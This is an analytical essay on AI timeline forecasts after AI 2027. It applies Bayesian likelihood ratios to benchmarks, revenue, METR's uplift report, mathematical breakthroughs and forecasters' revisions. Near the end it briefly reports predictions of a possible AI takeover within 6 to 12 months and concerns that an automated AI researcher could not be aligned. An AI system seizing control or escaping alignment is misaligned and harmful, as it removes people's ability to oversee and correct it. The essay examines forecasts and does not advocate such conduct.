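The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to accelerate, so it may seem odd to describe it with a constant. There is no contradiction in principle. Let *x* be how capable AI is, and suppose that in the scenario its growth depends on how capable it already is:

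d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*)

If reality is slower by the same factor at every level of capability, then

d*x*/d*t* = *m* × *f*(*x*)

Every stage, including the takeoff, takes 1/*m* times as long. The curve still bends upwards, but later and more gently, and the stretching formula holds exactly.

The trouble is the assumption that the factor is the same at every level. In 2025, the pace depended mostly on how quickly people could build data centres and improve training. In the takeoff, it depends on how good AI is at research and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows that research. A disappointing SWE-bench score in the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about either. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, the post's author raised a similar worry that small delays might compound if acceleration depends on reaching certain thresholds, but doubted that this would matter much.

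Here are three ways to continue from the end of 2025, when a world at 65% speed was three months behind the story:

| Assumption after 2025 | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality keeps to the scenario's speed and stays three months late | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Reality stays at 65% until coding is automated, then takeoff goes at the scenario's speed | December 2027 | November 2028 |
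| Reality stays at 65% throughout | December 2027 | May 2029 |

The 2025 data fit all three equally well, but their dates for the end of takeoff are 14 months apart. Other assumptions would spread the dates further. Data centres would keep growing during a delay, so a late takeoff would begin with more computing power than the one in the story and could be faster. If automated researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, takeoff could be much slower than 65% of the story's pace.

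The gradings give a reason to doubt the constant. In August 2026, uplift was far behind the other measures of AI's progress. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. METR's figure may well be too high, given how much uplift it requires. If it is roughly right, the 75% multiplier was already a bad guide to the takeoff when Kokotajlo used it. If it is wrong, one report moved the forecasters' estimate of the most important measure from well behind the scenario to ahead of it.

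The method therefore makes more sense in the second row of the table than in the third. The measured pace is some evidence about when coding will be automated, because the forecasters have been grading the period before that. The length of the takeoff has to be estimated separately.

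## Which observations separate a fast world from a slow one

A correct prediction supports a fast scenario only if people who expect slower progress would have thought it less likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades measure how closely events have followed *AI 2027*, but a sceptic in April 2025 could also have predicted bigger data centres, better benchmark scores and clumsy AI assistants by the end of that year. The grades alone therefore can't show that a takeoff is coming.

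Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the fast view is true) / P(observation if the slow view is true)

Suppose someone gives the fast view a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If they see something that is twice as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, the odds become 2 to 4, or 33%. If it is 1.1 times as likely, the odds become 1.1 to 4, or 22%.

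Ten observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would raise the chance of a fast world from 20% to 39%, but only if each gave new information. Benchmark scores, revenue and spending on data centres all tend to rise when investors put more money into AI, whether or not a takeoff is coming, so counting them separately largely means counting the same evidence three times.

Unreliable measurements are weaker evidence. Suppose the chance that AI is already making research much faster is 50% under the fast view and 10% under the slow view. A perfectly reliable measurement of a large speed-up would be five times as likely under the fast view, and would raise a 20% credence in that view to 56%. But if evaluators report a large speed-up 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, the chance of such a report is 50% under the fast view and 26% under the slow view. The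 report is then only 1.9 times as likely under the fast view, and raises the 20% credence to 32%. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence of this kind, though nobody knows its error rates.

### What both camps expected

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They doubt that a company can create human-level AI in the lab by scaling up language models. They think such an AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve. Steve Newman examined their assumptions in *Lab vs. Life*.

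Newman later argued that the explosive view and slower views like this one don't differ in their predictions until "strong AGI" exists. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this meant no earlier evidence could help anyone choose between them, although much of Newman's essay weighed such evidence. Newman changed the sentence to say the views don't differ *much*. Lifland still expected plenty of useful evidence before strong AGI, but he worried that people wouldn't change their minds because there might be no clearly decisive evidence.

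Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by the two camps, reports more overlap than they expected. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans on every benchmark that companies had cited for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and that at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably. Neither outcome would therefore show which camp was right.

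Both camps also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look basically as it did when they were writing. The *AI 2027* camp agreed to this "only barely", since its members' medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

That agreement has since ended. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Narayanan had told Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast that the world in 2027 would look more or less like the world in 2025. The next two years are therefore a much better test of these views than the last two.

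The early arrival of TED-AI would be stronger evidence for the fast view than its absence would be for the slow one. Suppose a fast forecaster gives it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a slow one gives it 3%. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1 in favour of the fast view, and someone who gave that view a 50% chance should move to 95%. If it doesn't, the ratio is only 2.4 to 1 in favour of the slow view, and the same person should move to 29%.

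### Two readings of the same revenue

In a discussion with Newman, Kokotajlo argued that AI companies' revenue is closely related to what their AI can do in the real world. Lifland thought stories about businesses struggling to use AI should count for little against such a steep revenue trend. Newman agreed that the revenue, about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the time, was extraordinary for such a young technology, but he thought it was very low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied.

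The two sides compared the same $60 billion figure with different things. Kokotajlo and Lifland's comparison counts against anyone who thought AI was useless outside demonstrations, while Newman's counts against anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of how much work AI can take over. Narayanan and Kapoor hold neither view, so the figure isn't much of a problem for them.

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* made a stronger claim, that extrapolating revenue and benchmark trends is now the conservative way to forecast. The trends could still break, it argued, but assuming that they will is no longer cautious. Yarrow Bouchard replied in May 2026 that the growth so far fits several explanations. Another objection in the discussion was that a trend needs a cause, because extrapolating a car's acceleration would eventually put it past the speed of light, and nobody expected Tesla to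 take over the world economy because it once grew quickly.

This objection works well against a forecast for 2040 but less well against one for 2028. At fivefold growth a year, $60 billion becomes $1.5 trillion in two years, which is enormous but physically possible. Revenue is still weak evidence for a takeoff, because the slow view never included a revenue forecast. In the joint article, both camps agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, which allows for very high revenue. If growth like that of 2026 had a 60% chance under the fast view and a 40% chance under the slow view, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and seeing such growth would raise a 20% probability of the fast view to 27%.

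It would help to know what companies are paying for AI to do. Both the fast and slow views predict that companies will pay for AI to assist their accountants. It would be much harder to explain on the slow view if a company paid for AI to run its accounts for a year with nobody checking.

### From automated coding to automated research

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Evidence for one claim may not bear on the others.

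Lifland told Newman that everyone agrees that research takes skills besides coding. Some people expect an AI that automates coding to help develop those other skills quickly. Others expect it to have nearly learned them already, because skill at coding carries over. A commenter on the joint article described a slower possibility, in which AI handles 60–70% of the work, including debugging and running experiments, but people still have to supply the ideas. If people can't do their 30–40% any faster, research can go at most 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast, however good the AI becomes at the rest.

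Research taste is therefore worth measuring directly, but two results from August 2026 seem to conflict. Brendan Halstead reported preliminary findings by P-Zero Research that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

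With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's score is therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the November scores don't show that newer models are worse. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance.

The two results can both be right, because P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, while TASTE compares a model's choices with expert opinion. The experts may be wrong about some pairs, but if other people agree with them 77% of the time, their verdicts must reflect something the models are missing.

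P-Zero's result matters more than TASTE's for whether AI can automate the research that makes AI more capable. Much of the taste this research needs concerns checkable results, because companies can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss or raises its scores. Parity with experts is still short of SAR, which has to replace a team of the world's best researchers. TASTE matters more for safety research and other fields where nobody can look up the answer. METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful is consistent with TASTE's result. If the P-Zero result holds up, a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of early SAR seems fair, but the result provides very little evidence about TED-AI.

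### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even full automation of AI research might not cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies already need exponentially more resources to maintain their current pace.

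A simple model shows what "sustain itself" means. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. The total is then

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. At *r* = 1 the improvements never die out, and above 1 they grow. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway.

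Naam wrote that his estimate could be wrong and that the field needs better data. He based it partly on seeing no sign of acceleration, but he was writing in September, before METR's report and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Those later figures are disputed, but given them, he could no longer assume there is no acceleration. A feedback loop that depends partly on people may also get stronger once AI no longer has to wait for them.

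Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to build and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 20 months. But if each generation takes at least one month, because companies have to train and test it, only eight would fit. That could still change the world, since growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord's result rules out the most extreme curves but doesn't predict how fast AI will improve in 2029.

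Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop can go very far on better software alone. He debated Kokotajlo that November on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he had given about 2045 for AI that could do everything a remote worker does.

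Kokotajlo replied that the limitations of current AI, such as needing far more data than people do, would "melt away" once AI had automated AI research. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute, so asserting it can't persuade someone who doubts it.

Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer than their dates suggest. Moving from a probability of 20% to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 4, such as two independent observations with a ratio of 2 each. From 10%, it takes a ratio of 9. Erdil also expects a lot of progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so those developments wouldn't be evidence against his view.

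Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that this was the right debate. When he published Naam's argument on his blog, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion in 2027. A slow view can still involve very powerful AI.

### From automated research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection to the November forecasts concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is another milestone that AI research will reach, so anything that brings SAR closer brings TED-AI closer too. But people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research. They expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI needs data from fields where data are slow to collect, so evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up gives them no reason to change their estimate of that delay.

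This is right about the link itself, but the evidence should still change a sceptic's overall forecast. Suppose two people both raise their chance of SAR by the end of 2027 from 25% to 50%. One gives TED-AI an 80% chance of following almost at once, and the other gives it 10%.

| Chance that TED-AI follows quickly | TED-AI forecast before | TED-AI forecast after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
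| 10% | 2.5% | 5% |

Both forecasts double, but the sceptic's rises only to 5%. Measuring research speed can't settle their disagreement over the 80% and the 10%.

Lifland and colleagues have to be confident that TED-AI would soon follow SAR. If TED-AI has at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, and SAR has to come first, then a SAR that arrives in 2027 must have at least a 35% chance of being followed by TED-AI that same year. The usual reason to expect a short gap, given by Mowshowitz, is that a company with SAR can use it to build better AI.

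*AI 2027*'s own estimates show how much this depends on speeding up nearly everything. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* recounts that its forecasters put 95 years of unaided human work between an AI that is superintelligent at AI research and one that is superintelligent at everything. They expected the first of these AIs to make progress 250 times as fast, so the 95 years would take less than five months. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, is that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole can go:

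overall speed = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Here *w* is the share of the work that stays at its old speed and *s* is how much faster the rest becomes. With *s* at 250, small values of *w* make an enormous difference:

| Share of the 95 years that AI can't speed up | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.6 months |
| 1% | 16 months |
| 10% | nearly 10 years |

A sceptic can therefore accept that AI will be good at research and still doubt a fast timeline, if a tenth of the work is waiting for patients to recover, customers to respond or courts to decide. Someone who expects a fast timeline can answer that AI would reduce the waiting by learning more from each result or running many trials at once.

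In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel conceded that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argued that AI research has many stand-ins for general ability that companies can measure, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also pointed out that methods invented for one purpose tend to work for others. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding.

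The researcher Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure takes most of the effort. A company needs data to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't raise by cheating. Patel replied with a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data had contributed more to progress than better model designs, but that the data had improved mainly because people filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in law or medicine, so automated researchers presumably could too.

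That is good evidence about pretraining, and it weakens the claim that every field needs its own experts to supply data. It is weaker evidence about post-training, because loss doesn't capture those gains. Epoch AI found that progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, which also suggests that training on maths and code only partly carries over to other tasks.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) notes that the AI industry once stood out for pursuing general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research. If companies put most of their effort into those two fields, the gap between AI research and everything else could be wider when SAR arrives than it is today, though it might still close quickly.

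### What the breakthroughs in mathematics show

In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

How much this should change someone's mind about a takeoff depends on which slow view they compare with the fast one. Suppose the fast view implied a 60% chance of breakthroughs of this size by the end of 2026.

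| Slow view | Chance it gave to the breakthroughs | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models can't produce important new ideas | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| AI will excel wherever a computer can check the answer, and lag elsewhere | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |

The percentages are invented, but the contrast is real. The breakthroughs are strong evidence against the view that language models were close to their limits, but little evidence against the view that hard-to-check work will hold AI back.

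Actual forecasters were more surprised than that second row suggests. In the joint article, both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, that expectation already looks wrong. Erdil admitted in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that AI had progressed faster in mathematics than he had predicted. People who predicted before 2026 that AI would succeed in maths first, because a computer can check it, deserve more credit than people who offer that explanation now.

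Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, a failed attempt uses up only computing power, and the checker applies the same standard every time. AI research shares some of these advantages. A company can quickly test an idea on a small model, but finding out whether it works on a large one may take an expensive training run. A new management structure or school curriculum might take years to judge, and people would still argue about the result. The breakthroughs are therefore better evidence for the step to SAR than for the step from SAR to TED-AI.

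Patel's own example supports this distinction. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. If skill at checkable tasks carried over easily to other tasks, a system that good at mathematics should also be able to edit videos well.

Mathematics also involves judgments that no program can check, such as which questions are worth asking and which proofs help people understand a subject. Counting lines shows that the new Riemann proof is shorter, but only mathematicians can judge whether it is illuminating. If they started choosing problems on AI's advice because the advice kept turning out well, that would be stronger evidence of TED-AI than a proof of another famous theorem.

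### What to look for next

The table compares two views. On the fast view, SAR arrives by about 2028 and TED-AI follows within a year. On the slow view, other fields take many more years, whether or not SAR comes soon. The ratios are rough judgements, and those in rows that share a cause shouldn't be multiplied together.

| Observation | View it favours | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
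| AI reaches the top score on every benchmark from 2025 | Neither | About 1 | Both camps expected it by 2027 or 2028 |
| AI can beat any game on Steam | Neither | 1.1 | Erdil expects it too |
| AI learns unfamiliar games as quickly as people do | Fast | 2 | It would remove a limitation that slow forecasters expect to last |
| AI companies' revenue grows fivefold in 2027 | Fast | 1.5 | A very useful normal technology could also do this |
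| AI proves several more famous theorems | Fast | 1.1 | After 2026, both views predict it |
| Researchers at a leading company would rather lose 90% of their computing power for experiments than lose AI | Fast | 3 | It would show a very large uplift, though only for AI research |
| AI matches experts on tests like TASTE without training on them | Fast | 4 | Slow forecasters expect judgement without checkable answers to lag |
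| Each generation of AI takes as long to build as the one before, even after AI automates most research | Slow | 3 | An explosive takeoff needs the loop to get shorter |
| No SAR by the end of 2028, with no deliberate slowdown | Slow | 2 | The fast view makes this unlikely, but only moderately so |
| SAR has existed for a year, and AI is still unreliable at work that is hard to check | Slow | 5 | This is the delay that slow forecasters predict |
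| Within a year of SAR, AI outperforms top experts in fields where it had little new data | Fast | 20 | The slow view says this can't happen quickly |

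## How forecasters revised their dates, and where impressions came in

Before forecasters can use a likelihood ratio to revise a forecast, they must judge how surprising an observation is under each view, and they often do this by feel. Between April 2025 and the start of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030. According to Patel, by November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

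| When | Who | Forecast | Before | After | Stated evidence | Personal judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | GPT-5 fell short of the fastest progress he had thought plausible | How fast the time horizon will grow, and how far benchmarks are from real research |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | A better model, with mistakes corrected | A year added to the model's date for AC |
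| December 2025 | Lifland | Median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | The same model | Extra time for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% | New models and demonstrations beat his expectations | His own trials of AI on large projects |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Median for AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons | How impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6 |
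| April 2026 | Lifland | Median for AC | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons | His estimate of the current doubling time |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Median for AC | Mid-2028 | Slightly earlier | Three methods gave similar dates | The inputs to all three |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | How far to trust METR's guess about the cause |
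| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence | Most of a decade away | By 2030 | AI's breakthroughs in mathematics | Whether AI research will follow mathematics |

### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Greenblatt moved his dates later after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, although AI was improving faster than before. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning could plausibly have raised the horizon to eight hours by then, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Someone who had expected 2025 to look like 2024 could reasonably have moved their dates earlier after seeing the same figures.

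His new dates also depended on guesses about what would happen next. He expected the horizon to double every 170 days, because he suspected that OpenAI's o3 had given the 2025 trend a one-time boost. At 80% success, going from GPT-5's 25 minutes to a working month takes about 8.6 doublings:

8.6 × 170 days ≈ 4 years

At 135 days per doubling, the same growth would take 3.2 years. He then guessed that getting from month-long benchmark tasks to fully automated research engineering would take about two more years, a figure that could not be derived from METR's data.

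The AI Futures Project's revision in December 2025 was larger and had less to do with any new AI. The group dated full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, mostly because it had corrected mistakes and revised estimates. In January it changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, hoping to reduce public confusion. Visitors then saw earlier dates, although neither forecaster had changed his mind.

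In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. Redwood Research reported that he had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026 and to see large gains from it.

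Greenblatt's probability for roughly the same deadline was 25% at the beginning of 2025, 15% after GPT-5, and just under 30% after Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. The last forecast implies a higher chance per year than the first because he had less than three years left by then, down from four. Assuming the chance per year stays constant until the deadline, it was about 7% in the first forecast, 5% in the second and 11% in the third.

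He called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning they tended to change when he thought about them more. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, for example, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked more closely at his own numbers and decided he was close to Lifland.

For that update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, a change that Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

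A rough calculation shows how much that impression mattered. Suppose the best AI had an 80% time horizon of one hour, the horizon grows exponentially, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Months until AC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 50 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 44 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by six. Both figures would be smaller in the AI Futures Model, where each doubling is easier than the one before. The second would shrink more because the lower requirement removes only the last and easiest doublings. Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 therefore probably explains a quarter or less of the change in his date. Most of the change came from the doubling time, which is based on data, though he still had to choose which part of the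 trend to extend.

Lowering the requirement is reasonable if AI with a given horizon turns out to be more useful than expected. But Opus 4.6 also had a longer measured horizon than earlier models, and the trend already included that result. If Kokotajlo was impressed mainly because the model could do longer tasks, he counted the same improvement twice, once in the trend and once in the lower requirement.

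Kokotajlo and colleagues gave other reasons that month. One was that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Another was that AC would also arrive in 2028 if events moved at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Their medians for AC and TED-AI both moved earlier by about a year and a half, so the evidence about coding brought the whole forecast forward.

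### Agreement in August

By August 2026, the group had three methods for dating AC, and Kokotajlo took their similar answers as a reason for slightly more confidence. The question is how many independent opinions the three methods amount to. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

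independent estimates. With three methods and a correlation of 0.7, that is 1.25. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.9.

Nobody knows the correlation, but it was probably high because the methods shared many guesses and assumptions. If the forecasters were generally too pessimistic about how soon AI would speed up research, all three dates would be too late.

Less than three months after the three methods agreed, the forecasters decided that events were moving much faster than any of the three implied. By that judgement, the methods shared a mistake that their agreement had not revealed. The November judgement could be wrong too, but the August and November forecasts can't both have been good.

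### The November forecast

The AI Futures Project published its next update on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. The group wanted to publish it quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

From METR's central guesses, a doubling of Anthropic's speed with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, Lifland and colleagues estimated an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Taking 80% of the doubling in logarithmic terms gives about that figure:

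2^0.8 = 1.74

Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration at least that large by November. In response, the group kept the model and all its input ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7x estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months away.

The date moved later when the group also required simulations to match an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026. The benefit from AI (the acceleration minus 1) would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. It grew even faster in a typical simulation that matched only the November figure. The February 2027 date came partly from simulations in which AI had contributed much less in May than the group believed, which is a good reason not to take it literally.

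The authors also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Simulations that match 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much uplift each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
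| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain a takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Some of these methods make a cautious assumption. The straight-line method assumes that AI won't speed up research any further, but still puts SAR in 2027. The method based on ECI gives July if AI did almost nothing to speed up research a year earlier, and December, the latest date in the table, if staff's estimates of their uplift are accurate. Those estimates are probably too high.

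But most of the methods rely on evidence about one company. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, or if Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI was helping them, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

Discarding the simulations that didn't match also treats METR's estimate as if it were correct. Suppose an acceleration of at least 1.7x really had a 4% chance, and METR would report one 60% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. Then the chance that it is real, given the report, is

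(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The 60% and 10% are invented, but they illustrate why someone who trusted the model should still have doubted the acceleration after reading METR's report. The forecasters concluded that the model had been wrong, which is sensible after a surprise this large. But the filtered simulations come from the same model, so they are now harder to trust. The forecasters looked for the mistake in the model's inputs and structure but couldn't reach strong conclusions. The simpler methods therefore support a 2027 date better than the filtered model does.

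All the authors now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They wrote that many things had influenced them, METR's report most of all.

The title of the update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, sounds more certain than these numbers. It also leaves out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies were not on track to align an SAR and that China could probably steal the training recipe. If companies or governments took this advice, the forecast would no longer apply, and nobody would learn whether it had been right.

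### Who else changed their minds

METR's report also had a large effect outside the AI Futures Project. The day after it came out, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, and so was relying on the public evidence.

Patel, by contrast, changed his mind largely because of how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay published that November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

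He still thought he had been right about the AI of the time. For a year and a half he had argued that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and in Patel he still said it was naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He had changed his mind about what AI research would do about those weaknesses. His new date therefore depends heavily on whether progress in mathematics predicts progress in AI research.

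Paul Christiano gave three days of talks that November and recorded an interview with Patel. Mowshowitz presented Christiano's new predictions, including a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, as one of two prominent reactions to METR's report. These predictions can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's dates. Mowshowitz distinguished the time until AI reaches a given level of ability from the time until people can no longer change what happens, and from several later points. A forecaster who expects SAR in 2027 might think a takeover will come years later, or never.

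Croxton's headline quoted "I was seriously wrong", but not everyone who revised their dates went as far as the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz thought the changes were in the right direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than a possibility.

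Erdil moved less, from about 2045 to 2040, though the two dates were for different milestones. Patel had expected a debate between him and Kokotajlo but found they agreed on more than he had thought. Both thought even the lower probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 was high enough that the world needed a plan.

 

Naam did not move towards the fast forecasts. On 21 November, 16 days after METR's report, he published an article arguing that internal figures from OpenAI and Google contradicted them. He calculated that the time horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

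The slow growth is a bigger problem for fast forecasts than the ratios are. If a fixed share of real tasks is impossible, every model's horizon shrinks by about the same factor and the growth rate stays the same, so impossible tasks can't explain why the gap is widening. Staff probably give AI harder and messier work as it improves, which might explain it.

### Where impressions come in

Hands-on experience with a new model is one of the largest unmeasured influences on forecasts, and it can reveal things that benchmarks miss. In Greenblatt's trials on large software projects, the AI would stop before trying any serious improvements, and he had to remind it to keep going and to tidy its code. But he declined to say exactly what the projects were, so readers have to trust his account of how hard they were and how well the AI did.

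Forecasters also defer to each other. In August, Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in uplift than staff surveys suggested, partly because of Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions. This assumption delayed his date for AC in the simple uplift model by six months.

It is hard to tell how many separate opinions there are among people who talk to each other often. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Redwood Research thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with its article on Anthropic's prediction. Such feedback catches mistakes but also spreads assumptions, so if four people reach similar dates after reading each other's drafts, their forecasts are not four independent ones.

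One participant in the discussion *Do confident short timelines make sense?* reported a median for superintelligence that was decades away after talking to some colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo or another colleague. *AI 2027* had also strengthened this participant's belief in short timelines by arguing that language models don't have to improve steadily at everything to be on the way to superintelligence. It is reasonable to change one's mind because of a good argument, but someone who later cites this participant's view as support for *AI 2027* is counting that argument twice.

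Confidence inside AI companies has also influenced forecasters. Kokotajlo and colleagues opened *AI 2027* by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that some company researchers they respected still expected automated research sooner than they did. They gave this a little weight, reasoning that they would have good reason to doubt AC was possible by 2029 if nobody at the companies thought it was.

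The reasoning is sound, but it supports only a very small change. Suppose the chance of finding some confident researchers at these companies is 99% if AC is coming by 2029 and 90% if it isn't. Finding them then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, while finding none would have a ratio of 10 in the other direction. Confident researchers are likely even if AC isn't coming by 2029, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees own shares whose price depends on such expectations.

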